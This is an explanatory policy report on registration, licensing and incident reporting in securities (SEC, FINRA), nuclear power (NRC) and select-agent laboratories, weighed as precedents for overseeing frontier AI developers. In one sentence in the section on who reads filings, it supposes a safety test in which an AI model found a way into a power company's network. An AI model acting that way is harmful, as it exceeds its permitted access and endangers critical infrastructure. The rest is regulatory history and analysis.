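# Registration, licensing and incident reporting in securities, nuclear power and high-hazard laboratories as precedents for AI oversight

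## What registers, licences and incident reports do

Governments oversee many hazardous or easily abused activities by requiring the people who do them to identify themselves, get permission, or report what goes wrong. In the United States, a company must generally file a description of its business with a federal agency before it offers shares to the public. A utility needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor, and a laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria must be listed in a federal database and report any spill that exposes a worker. Researchers and legislators are now studying these regimes for ways to oversee the companies that build the most advanced AI.

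An agency cannot inspect, warn or penalise an organisation it does not know exists, and it cannot learn from an accident that nobody reports. *Congress admits biosafety gaps*, McCook's report for a science magazine, describes a 2007 congressional hearing where both problems came up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the hearing that the federal government did not know how many laboratories worked at the two highest levels of biological containment, or where they were. None of the twelve agencies that answered the GAO's survey was responsible for keeping count. Laboratories that worked with the SARS virus or hantavirus, which federal controls on dangerous pathogens did not then cover, had no duty to report mishaps.

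### Six legal tools

Notification means telling an authority that one is doing something, without needing its consent. In June 2002 Congress gave everyone in the country who held a listed human pathogen or toxin until 10 September to tell the health department. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collected the notifications, did not know who the holders were. Its *Notice of OMB Approval of Data Collection* (2002) describes a plan to post forms to about 190,000 facilities and require a reply even from those with nothing to declare. Several commenters asked the CDC to reconsider that requirement. The agency conceded that the law did not explicitly address declarations of non-possession, but replied that it needed them to know the "potential universe of possessors". At the CDC's estimate of two hours a form, full compliance would have taken about 380,000 hours. By the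 end of 2003 the resulting register held 521 organisations, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2023), which keeps it. Some holders had presumably given up their stocks or qualified for an exemption by then, but the proportion gives an idea of how much work it takes to find a small regulated group when nobody has kept a list.

Registration requires an entry in an official register, with specified information, before someone may act. A company that wants to sell securities (shares, bonds and similar investments) to the public must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. The SEC says the company must describe its business, property and management, as well as the security on offer, and supply financial statements that independent accountants have certified.

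A licence is a permission that an authority may refuse, attach conditions to, suspend or revoke. Nuclear reactors are the standard example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can take up to five years to review an application for a new reactor, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. EIA's *U.S. nuclear industry* also notes that the NRC approves reactor designs separately from building or operating a plant. A company with an approved design may therefore still need permission to build.

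Disclosure is information that the law requires someone to publish so that others can act on it. The filings for a share offering become public shortly after the SEC receives them, and anyone can read them in its online database, EDGAR. The SEC chairman's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Financial Services Committee* (Atkins, 2026) puts the cost of producing public companies' annual reports at $2.7 billion a year. Registration can also inform a government without informing the public. The 2002 law on pathogens protects certain information about registered laboratories (CDC, *The Select Agent Rule*, 2002), because a public directory of anthrax stocks would help a thief.

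An event report is due within a set time after a defined occurrence, unlike an annual report, which is due on a fixed date whether or not anything has happened. Under the law that created the NRC, any director or responsible officer of a nuclear firm who learns of a violation, or of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, must notify the commission. Knowing failure to do so brings a civil penalty, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. The words "could create" extend the duty to faults that have not yet hurt anyone. Safety specialists use the term near miss for an occurrence that did no harm but could have if one or more further safeguards had failed.

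Finally, officials inspect regulated organisations in person, so the authority does not depend entirely on what those organisations choose to write down. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the NRC graded 95 reactors on their performance in 2025 and put 90 of them in the best of five categories. Even those 90 stay under a baseline programme that takes thousands of inspection hours for each reactor. The other five have one or two items of low safety significance to resolve and get extra visits. A reactor in the bottom category has to shut down.

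### What "registration" can mean

"Registration" has different meanings in these fields. When a company registers securities, SEC staff may check that the filing contains what the rules require, but they do not judge the merits of the investment. A company with poor prospects can register if it describes itself honestly. Under the section of the Securities Act reprinted in Justia's *1994 US Code* (1994), registration is not a finding that the filing is true or an approval of the security, and it is unlawful to tell a prospective buyer otherwise. SEC's *Investor Alert* warns about sellers who present a filing in the agency's database as SEC approval.

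Registration to hold dangerous pathogens is in effect a licence. Only registered laboratories may hold the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as select agents. In 2003, a new applicant could not work with them until the Federal Select Agent Program had completed its registration, and officials can suspend or revoke all or part of a registration. The programme reports that in 2024 three organisations applied for new registrations, twelve more applications were pending from earlier years, and officials approved seven. They suspended or revoked no registrations. Officials also decide which individuals may have access, and that year they barred 18 people after FBI records checks.

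Registration with the SEC shows an investor that papers have been filed, whereas registration to work with anthrax means that officials have reviewed the laboratory and can stop the work. Writing about AI has the same ambiguity. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register of advanced AI models and cites the select agent programme as one of its precedents, but it rules out licensing requirements and mandatory standards for its own register, which makes the proposal much closer to the securities model. Readers of a proposal to "register" AI developers can tell which kind of registration it means by checking what the authority may do once it has the form.

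### The three sectors

American securities law dates from the Securities Act of 1933, which *Selling securities is a serious business* (Gopman, 2006) describes as a response to the stock market crash of 1929. Congress created the SEC a year later. PLI's *SEC Publishes Updated Market Statistics* (2026) cites SEC figures showing 7,754 issuers in the first quarter of 2026; only 4,761 companies were listed on a stock exchange in September 2025, according to Atkins. The SEC's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) reports that the agency oversees more than 33,000 other entities, including over 15,900 investment advisers and over 13,500 registered funds. The SEC supervises brokers jointly with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under SEC oversight. In 2025, FINRA had 3,184 member firms with 639,723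 registered representatives, the people who deal with customers.

In nuclear power, by contrast, the law came before the industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible, and the first commercial plants began generating electricity in 1958. The Act made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. By 1974, according to the NRC's *Our History*, the agency's safety work had come under such strong attack that Congress abolished the agency. Supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in separate agencies. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the NRC, which opened in January 1975. No reactor disaster prompted that change. The accident that reshaped American practice, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, came in March 1979 and melted about half of a reactor's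 core without a major release of dangerous radiation. The EIA counted 94 operating reactors at 54 plants in March 2026. The NRC's figure of 95 includes Palisades in Michigan, which had returned to operational status but had not yet restarted when the commission sent out its grades.

The US pathogen rules began with a case in 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria from a legitimate supplier. No law barred Harris from having them, so prosecutors could charge him only with mail fraud, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported. In 1996 Congress passed a law that made laboratories register before they sent or received listed agents, but not if they only kept them. In the autumn of 2001, someone sent anthrax through the US mail, killing five people and infecting 17 others, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2002). Investigators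 had to consider that the anthrax might have come from an American laboratory, but the law did not require the government to know which laboratories had any. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended registration to everyone who possesses a listed agent. Programme staff told the GAO that this could increase their responsibilities tenfold, because many more facilities held the agents than had registered to transfer them.

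Today the CDC runs the programme jointly with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The list has 63 agents and toxins, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us*. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered, fewer than half as many as in 2003. Universities make up 36% of them and government laboratories 42%, by the Program's breakdown. Commercial companies, which are what regulators usually oversee in the other two sectors, account for 17%.

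| Sector | Main laws and agency | Covered now | What prompted the law | What the authority decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | Securities Act of 1933; SEC | 7,754 issuers, plus brokers, advisers and funds | The crash of 1929 | For an offering: whether the filing discloses enough |
| Nuclear power | Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Energy Reorganization Act of 1974; NRC | 94 operating reactors at 54 plants | The opening of a new industry, then distrust of an agency that also promoted it | Whether a plant may be built and run |
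| High-hazard laboratories | Acts of 1996 and 2002; CDC and APHIS | 230 organisations, 8,902 approved people | The plague order of 1995 and the anthrax letters of 2001 | Whether a laboratory, and each person in it, may have the agent |

### The AI terms

The AI models at issue here are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer processes enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, much as any competent laboratory can grow bacteria from a vial. Unlike stealing a vial, however, copying a file leaves the original in place, so regulators cannot rely on stocktaking to detect a theft.

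Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it in advance from the planned size of the model and its data, whereas nobody knows quite what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. McKernon and colleagues list both training compute and the number of weights among the things to register.

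A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Each law defines the term differently, but the group has been small. Before its 2023 AI summit, the British government asked six companies for their safety policies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The list comes from *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), a study that searched the whole US federal government for agencies worth examining as models for AI regulation.

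### Why these sectors come up in debates about AI

Most comparisons between AI and older industries rest on a writer's intuition, but Anderson-Samways and colleagues used a systematic method. They scored agencies on five measures: how many restrictions their rules contain, how many of their staff hold doctorates, how heavily they have fined very large companies, and how often their rules use the vocabulary of risk assessment and of uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest overall by a wide margin, while the SEC came in the 99th percentile and the NRC in the 98th. The SEC was at the very top for fines on powerful firms, where the NRC reached only the 48th percentile, but the NRC scored higher on expertise. Counting words in regulations is crude, and the researchers caution that a high score is a reason to look at an agency, not an endorsement of its approach. They also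 tried to measure attention to rare, extreme risks but had to discard the results as invalid, so the ranking leaves out the feature for which people most often bring up nuclear power. They left the health department out of their table because most of its score came from work other than regulation, so the select agent programme had little chance to appear.

The case for using securities as a precedent is that insiders hold the information. A company's managers know its debts and prospects, while outsiders depend on what the managers tell them. The Securities Act of 1933 made this disclosure, which had been voluntary, a legal duty. McKernon and colleagues describe governments in a similar position in 2024, relying on what AI developers volunteered about their models' capabilities and risks.

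The worst nuclear accidents are rare and severe, so a regulator cannot wait for a long record of meltdowns to show which designs are safe. It has to judge a plant before the plant runs, then learn what it can from minor faults. The accident at Three Mile Island grew out of small equipment failures, and afterwards the NRC gave much more weight to severe accidents that begin this way and to the operating histories of plants. People who think advanced AI will fail rarely but severely expect the same difficulty, with far fewer years of operation to learn from.

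Pathogen laboratories are relevant because the danger arises during the research itself. A researcher can catch a disease from a culture that nobody meant to sell, and a thief can steal the culture from the freezer. The pathogen rules apply from the moment of possession, whereas much safety law takes effect when a product reaches customers. An AI model may likewise be open to theft or misuse while its developer is still testing it or using it only in-house. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before deploying it publicly, so a model that never leaves the company might never enter the register.

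## Companies that sell securities: registration as disclosure

Alder Pumps is a hypothetical company that makes irrigation equipment. Its founders and a few wealthy backers own all the shares, which they bought in private sales exempt from registration. Alder now wants to raise $80 million from the public for a second factory. It must therefore register the offering with the SEC, and investors can sue the people who sign the filing if it misleads them.

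### From private firm to listed company

The Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to sell shares to the public until its registration statement takes effect. For a first sale, most companies use Form S-1. Alder's would describe its products, competitors, executive pay and plans for the money, and would include audited accounts and a list of risks. If one dealer bought 40% of its pumps and the company had lost money three years running, Alder would have to disclose both facts.

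SEC staff may review an entire filing, only its financial statements, or a single issue, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019). They send the company written questions, such as why Alder counts a pump as sold when the dealer can still return it. Alder answers by letter and either defends its accounting or amends the filing. The SEC publishes both sides' letters no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends, so other companies can see what the staff objected to and which answers satisfied them. If a filing is too poor to review, the staff write to the company and defer the review until it has fixed the problems, according to *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018).

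Meanwhile, Alder's managers and its investment banks present the company to large investors and note how many shares each might buy. According to Mondaq's *What's the Deal?*, once the staff have no more questions and there is enough demand, Alder asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective, usually after the market closes on the day it sets the share price. The declaration means that the staff have finished reviewing the disclosure. Investors who think Alder's dependence on one dealer is reckless can offer less or decline to buy, and if enough of them do, the sale fails.

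Under the 1933 Act, a registration statement takes effect by default 20 days after filing unless the SEC intervenes. Companies usually add a "delaying amendment", a sentence that postpones effectiveness until the SEC declares the statement effective. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, companies could leave this sentence out and let their statements take effect after 20 days. Afterwards the SEC told companies that had left it out that they did not need to put it back, according to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Address Questions on Pending Filings in Post-Government Shutdown Guidance*, though they still had to make sure that their filings contained no material misstatements. By contrast, a company with a finished reactor but no licence would have had to wait for the regulator to reopen.

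### Reports after the sale

Alder now comes under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires regular reports for as long as the public holds its shares. The annual report, Form 10-K, contains audited accounts and management's explanation of them. Three times a year Alder also files a shorter report, Form 10-Q. An outside accountant reviews the figures in it but does not audit them, which means the accountant reports any changes that appear necessary but gives no opinion on whether the figures are fairly presented.

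Companies use Form 8-K, which dates from 1936, to report sudden events. The SEC lists the events that require one, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a chief executive, and the usual deadline is four business days. Shadow SEC (2026), a group that comments on the agency's proposals, points out that American companies answer set questions and have no general duty to publish important news as soon as they have it. If Alder learns that a competitor has designed a much better pump, it can generally keep quiet until its next periodic report. A listed company in the European Union must publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible, whatever the subject. The American list is easier to follow and enforce, but someone has to anticipate each kind of event.

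The SEC added cyberattacks to the list in 2023. Before that, companies had reported only 43% of 2021 breaches in SEC filings, with an average delay of 79 days, according to SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures*. Under the new Item 1.05, a company must describe an incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact within four business days of deciding that it is material, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. In securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company makes that judgement itself, but the rule forbids it to delay unreasonably. If the company does not yet know something that the form asks for, it files what it has and adds the rest within four business days of finding out. According to Greenberg Traurig's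 *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, companies increasingly report lesser incidents under a separate heading for other events. This helps readers tell which incidents are serious.

*Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) reports that five banking and securities associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to abolish the cyber item. The deadline can force a company to announce a break-in while it is still trying to get the intruder out, although the Attorney General can postpone a disclosure that would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. In November 2023, shortly before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to file.

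### What makes the filings credible

The law relies mostly on the threat of lawsuits to keep Alder's filings accurate, since SEC staff do not visit its warehouse to count pumps. If the registration statement contains a material untruth or omission, people who bought the shares can sue Alder without showing that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors, the investment banks that sold the shares, and the accountants for the parts they certified. These other defendants can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, so the banks send lawyers to read Alder's contracts and telephone its customers before the sale. The threat is weaker for later reports, because investors who sue over a false 10-K must usually prove intent or recklessness.

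Outside auditors check the annual accounts, but the company pays them. This arrangement failed at Enron, an energy trader that had been one of the largest companies in America. Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, some run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts while earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Enron filed annual reports with the SEC, but when the company went bankrupt in December 2001, SEC staff had not reviewed one for several years.

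Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A company's chief executive and finance chief must now personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and a knowingly false certification is a crime. Management must also report each year on internal controls, the procedures that keep the company's figures accurate. At Alder, one such control might prevent the employee who approves payments from adding new suppliers, since someone who could do both could pay an invented supplier. At larger companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion on the controls. The Act also created a board to inspect auditors, restricted the other services they may sell to the companies they audit, and required the SEC to review every reporting company at least once every three years.

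An internal-control report covers whether the company would notice an error in its accounts, which the accounts themselves do not show. Honest managers can publish false figures because nobody told them about a problem, and a signature does not help much if the person signing cannot check the figures.

### Quarterly or twice a year

The SEC has changed how often companies must report. It required quarterly sales figures from 1946 to 1953, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970, according to its *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). That release, issued in May 2026, proposed letting each company choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. President Trump had called for a switch to half-yearly reporting in a social media post the previous September (White & Case, *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*, 2026). A half-yearly report, on a new Form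 10-S, would require the same information as a 10-Q but cover six months. The officers' certifications and the internal-control rules would stay, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. The change was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented a group of professors' argument that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

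The argument for letting companies choose is that they differ. Investors in a biotechnology company with no sales may find nothing they care about in a quarterly report, because they are waiting for the results of a drug trial. *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets* (Atkins, 2026) presented the option as one of several changes meant to bring more companies to the stock market. The SEC's economic analysis put the yearly benefits at about $394 million and the costs at $159 million, according to a summary by MFA (2026), an investment industry group. CCMR (2026), a research body that studies financial regulation, reviewed the academic literature and expected minimal savings. Any total depends heavily on how many companies would switch, which the SEC said it could not estimate.

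The SEC's own release contains one of the better arguments against letting companies choose how often to report. Alder would weigh its own costs against the effect on its share price, with no reason to count the benefit to investors who use its results to value other pump makers. Managers may also want to delay bad news. Meanwhile, some professional investors can buy other information, such as satellite images of retailers' car parks, and trade on it against people who have none. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that investor and adviser bodies, including the CFA Institute, made a similar complaint about information gaps.

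Britain made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) found that the requirement did not materially affect how much companies invested, which counts against the common complaint that quarterly reporting makes managers neglect the long term. Fewer than a tenth of the companies they studied had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015. This suggests less would change than either side in the American debate expects. But British companies also had to publish price-sensitive news promptly, so their investors had less to lose from a longer gap between reports.

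### Whether compulsory disclosure works

Economists have argued for sixty years about whether registration protects investors. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), Stigler compared large new issues of industrial shares from 1923–28, before the SEC existed, with those from 1949–55. He measured each share's price against the market average to remove the effect of general booms and slumps. After one year, the earlier shares were worth on average 81.9% of what they would have been worth had they moved with the market, and the later ones 81.6%. ProMarket quotes his conclusion that registration "had no important effect on the quality of new securities sold to the public."

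Stigler's other figures are less damning. By the third year the later shares stood at 72.6% and the earlier ones at 56.2%, a statistically significant gap. He attributed this mainly to the many shares issued in 1928, just before the Depression. Results also varied much less in the 1950s, with a standard deviation after one year of 23.9 points, down from 43.7. Stigler thought this was because fewer young companies were selling shares. They made 38 of 53 issues in 1923–27 but only six of 26 in 1949–54. If registration drove sound young companies away, it did some harm. But results would also vary less if buyers could better tell what they were buying. Simon (1989) reexamined the period and also found a smaller spread, along with better average returns on shares of new companies traded outside the New York Stock Exchange, where buyers had previously overpaid.

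Benston (1973) tested the effect of the 1934 Act on companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange. About three in five already published their sales figures before the law required it. If compulsory disclosure was valuable, the share prices of the other companies should have moved differently from theirs once the law took effect, but Benston found no meaningful difference. The weakness of this comparison is that the companies that already published sales figures also came under the new law, with its penalties for lying. If those penalties made everyone's figures more believable, both groups would have gained and the comparison would not have shown it.

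A change in the law in 1964 allowed a better test. Congress extended the reporting rules for listed companies to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that shares in the companies most affected rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Between the time the law was proposed and the time it took effect, those shares outperformed shares in similar listed companies, for which little had changed, by between 11.5% and 22.1%. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that the benefits to shareholders substantially outweighed the cost of compliance. The 3.5% figure is more reliable because other events had less time to affect share prices. Some of the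 gain may also have been money that insiders could no longer take from the companies as easily, which benefits shareholders but does not make the country richer.

The studies disagree partly because the companies they examined differed in how much they already disclosed. Benston's had largely been publishing accounts already, while many of the over-the-counter companies had published much less. The studies also measured different things. Stigler measured buyers' average returns, which can stay the same even when disclosure helps an honest company by raising the price it gets for its shares. This is because investors who know they lack information will pay less for shares, and may then earn an ordinary return on them. Greenstone and colleagues' study has the strongest design of the three because it used a comparison group from the same years. Mandatory disclosure probably does the most good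 where companies have been telling investors little.

Iliev (2010) studied the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by comparing small companies on either side of a legal threshold. Those whose publicly held shares were worth $75 million or more had to start reporting on internal controls in 2004, and those just below did not. The reports led companies to state their earnings more cautiously, which suggests that the requirement did some good. But audit fees at the companies that had to comply were nearly double those at the others, and on balance the rule reduced small companies' market value. Other researchers cited in the SEC's 2026 release found that the Act led to a spike in the number of companies leaving the reporting system, many of them already in financial trouble. Ewens and colleagues (2024) estimated that regulatory costs of all kinds explain about 7% of the fall since 2000 in the likelihood that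 a company goes public, so the Act has contributed less to the shortage of new listings than critics suppose. These studies measure costs better than benefits, because nobody can count the frauds that the Act prevented.

### Who reads the filings

Disclosure works for Alder because some people read company reports for a living. Fund managers read them to decide whether to buy, banks to decide whether to lend, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, to find signs of problems. In late 2000 the short seller Jim Chanos studied Enron's filings and noticed poor returns on its capital and baffling notes about deals with partnerships run by one of its executives. He bet against the shares a year before the company collapsed. The filings were misleading, but they contained enough information for a suspicious reader with a financial incentive to spot problems.

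A family that buys fifty Alder shares will probably never open the 10-K. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News, So Why Keep It?* points out that a common set of filings gives everyone equal access to information, but not the same ability to act on it. The family still gets some protection, because professionals who read the filings have already pushed the price it pays up or down.

An AI developer's safety filing might describe what its models can do, how the company tested them and what went wrong. Shareholders would read it mostly for signs of lawsuits, lost customers or a government ban. Their response to cyberattacks suggests how narrow that interest can be. Share prices have typically fallen only about 0.7% the day after a company reports an attack and 2.1% after five days, according to SecureWorld. The drops may be small because most attacks do little damage, but when thieves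 take customers' records, much of the loss falls on the customers and the company's profits may hardly suffer. Investors in an AI developer would likewise have little reason to worry about harm to strangers that the company won't have to pay for, and some might prefer an earlier launch to more testing.

Insurers may be the closest substitute for investors. An insurer that covers a developer against claims can charge more or refuse cover when the filing looks bad, but it has reason to do so only if courts hold developers liable for the damage they cause. A hospital or bank that buys access to a model can demand changes or go to a competitor, though it will put its own patients or accounts first. Independent researchers may understand the filing best but have the least power to act on it. A government agency could be given that power, but if it could stop a model's release because of what it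 read, registration would have become licensing. Some parts of a safety filing, such as a test in which a model found a way into a power company's network, would also be dangerous to publish, so perhaps only an agency or a few vetted outsiders could safely read them.

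## Brokers and advisers: registration of firms and people, and FINRA

The family that bought fifty Alder shares probably bought them through a broker. They could not learn from Alder's filing whether that broker was honest, so the law requires separate registers of the firms that trade for customers and the people who work there.

### How a firm and its staff register

A new brokerage firm applies for registration by filing Form BD with the SEC, listing its owners and managers, its lines of business, and any convictions or regulatory penalties. The SEC has 45 days to grant the registration or start proceedings to refuse it.

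To deal with the public, Reed's firm must join FINRA as well as register with the SEC, and it must usually register in each state where it has customers. FINRA examines her business plan, capital, staff and supervision procedures, and interviews her. It can reject the application or set conditions, such as a limit on how many brokers she may hire. According to FINRA's account of the membership rules, the Exchange Act requires it to have a fair procedure for turning applicants down. FINRA membership therefore works as a licence granted by a private body.

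Reed must also file a Form U4 for herself and each broker she hires. It covers ten years of employment, criminal charges, customer complaints, regulatory actions and bankruptcies. Her recruits give fingerprints for an FBI check and take a basic examination, then a specialised one for the work they will do. For most stockbrokers this is the Series 7, which has 125 multiple-choice questions on matters such as bond yields and what a broker may promise a customer. It tests knowledge, so it does not screen out people who plan to steal from customers.

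The firm must normally update the form within 30 days of a change. When a broker leaves, the firm files a Form U5 giving the reason, so that the next employer can find out about a dismissal. Former employers have some incentive to be vague, because brokers sometimes sue them for defamation over the filing.

A felony conviction automatically disqualifies a person for ten years, and certain court orders and regulators' bans have a similar effect. FINRA does not have to show that a convicted embezzler would steal again. A firm that still wants to hire a disqualified person has to apply for permission and normally has to propose close supervision.

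Much of this information is public. The family can look Reed up in BrokerCheck, FINRA's free online database, and see where she has worked, which examinations she has passed and many of the complaints against her. Brokers can ask to have a customer's complaint erased, so a broker whose record shows no complaints may still have received some.

### Advisers and private funds

Investment advisers charge for advice or for managing a client's money, whereas brokers are mainly paid for trades. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser files Form ADV. One part gives facts about the business, such as its owners, disciplinary history and how much money it manages. Another is a brochure for clients that explains fees and conflicts of interest in plain English. The SEC publishes both. Advisers managing less than about $100 million generally register with a state instead of the SEC.

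Advisers have no self-regulatory organization (SRO). The SEC supervises the larger ones itself, and its budget limits how many it can examine. A 2012 House bill would have required many advisers to join an SRO, but its sponsor gave up after advisers objected to the cost and to the likelihood that FINRA would be the SRO. As a result, a broker and an adviser who give a family much the same recommendation can answer to different bodies, and many people register as both.

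Hedge funds and other private funds take money from institutions and wealthy people, and they do not publish the reports that ordinary investment funds do. Before 2010, many of their managers did not have to register as advisers. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required most of the larger managers to register and to report each fund's size, borrowing and main lenders on Form PF. The largest hedge fund managers report every quarter.

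The SEC keeps these reports confidential and shares them with a council of regulators that watches for threats to the whole financial system. If twenty funds each borrowed from the same three banks to buy the same bonds, a fall in price could force them all to sell at once, but only someone with all twenty reports could see that risk. Family offices, which manage a single family's fortune, are generally outside this system, as the collapse of the family office Archegos showed in 2021.

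A regulator that collected confidential safety reports from every AI developer in the same way might notice that several shared a security weakness. But outsiders could not check whether the regulator had acted on it.

### How FINRA works

FINRA charges its member firms fees based on their revenue, staff and trading, and charges individuals for registration and examinations. It gets no money from taxpayers. The industry can afford these fees. Member firms made $115 billion in pretax profits in 2025, up 34% from 2024, according to *How good was 2025 for brokerages* (Salinger, 2026). FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which might tempt it to fine firms to balance its budget, but it accounts for that money separately from its operating budget, and its board approves how to spend it (FINRA, 2026).

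The board has between 22 and 25 members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). The chief executive has one seat and the industry has ten. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms choose three, mid-size firms one and large firms three. Without those reserved seats, a few large banks could decide what supervision a firm like Reed's has to pay for. In mid-2026 the industry governors included people from J.P. Morgan, Merrill, Robinhood and much smaller firms. The board appoints public governors, such as the general counsel of a Texas teachers' pension fund, to the other seats.

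FINRA cannot make a rule alone. Its board must first authorise the proposal, and FINRA often asks members and the public for comments before filing it with the SEC. The SEC then publishes the proposal for comment and decides whether to approve it. On 22 January 2026, for example, FINRA filed changes to its rules on what investment banks may earn from selling a company's shares and on private sales of securities. On 23 April the SEC (2026) opened proceedings to decide whether to approve them. The SEC has up to 240 days from publication to decide, and a proposal takes effect by default if the SEC misses the deadline. FINRA's changes to its own fees can take effect on filing, although the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

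FINRA's examiners visit member firms, read their records and follow up complaints. One resulting case reached a federal appeals court in June 2026. Eric Smith owned most of a company whose subsidiary was a registered brokerage firm. He never registered because he thought that staying out of the firm's daily securities work would keep him outside FINRA's jurisdiction. According to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026), he directed the firm's brokers to sell bonds using documents he had prepared, some of which misstated the company's finances. Four investors put in $130,000. A routine examination and investors' complaints exposed the sales, and FINRA ordered him to repay the money and barred him from the industry.

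A person FINRA charges can settle or go before a hearing panel, and can appeal the panel's decision to a council within FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal appeals court. Smith lost at the SEC and in court. The judges held that the law gives FINRA power over people "associated with" a member firm, and that Smith was one of them because he controlled the firm. Without that provision, anyone could avoid discipline by hiring registered staff and giving them orders.

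FINRA's main sanction is exclusion from the securities industry. It cannot send anyone to prison, and an appeals court held in 2011 that it cannot sue to collect its fines. People usually pay because they cannot work in the industry until they do, so someone who has already decided to leave has much less reason to pay.

### From brokers' club to supervised regulator

In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would discipline their own members under SEC oversight. The government had too few staff to police thousands of small firms, and brokers preferred a regulator made up of people who knew the business. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. Membership was voluntary, although members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Congress made it compulsory for most firms in 1983.

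Self-regulation also gave competitors a place to agree on prices. The New York Stock Exchange, another SRO, had long set minimum commissions for its members, until the SEC ended the practice in May 1975. The Securities Acts Amendments, passed a month later, required SROs to get SEC approval for most rule changes and let the SEC rewrite their rules itself. They also required SROs to enforce securities law against their members and let the SEC penalise SROs that didn't.

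The next big failure was on Nasdaq, a share market that the NASD owned, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛. Dealers earn the gap between their buying and selling prices, and avoiding odd eighths raised the smallest possible gap from 12.5 cents a share to 25. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in the shares of several of the biggest companies began using odd eighths almost immediately, which made it hard to believe that they had avoided them for technical reasons.

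These dealers belonged to the body that was supposed to police them. In *FINRA Governance Review*, Stoltmann and Edwards, lawyers who represent investors, use the scandal and the NASD's failure to act as an argument against industry control. In August 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had not properly enforced some of its rules or investigated possible violations of them, and that dealers had too much influence over it. The NASD settled and accepted 14 undertakings, including giving people from outside the industry a substantial share of the seats on its governing bodies. According to a later SEC notice (2011), the settlement also greatly reduced the role of district committees, on which local brokers had helped decide whether to bring cases against other brokers.

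The NASD later sold Nasdaq and merged in 2007 with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA. FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. In 2004 the SEC proposed requiring every SRO's board to have an independent majority, but it never adopted the rule.

In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that public governors would hold between 41.7% and 47.4% of the seats, excluding the chief executive's. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the sale of Nasdaq removed the conflict behind the 1996 order, and that its professional staff now decide whom to prosecute. Both points are fair, but FINRA's members still have an interest in the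 rules on their own pay, capital and supervision. PIABA, an association of investors' lawyers, instead wants Congress to guarantee a public majority by law (*FINRA One Pager*, 2026).

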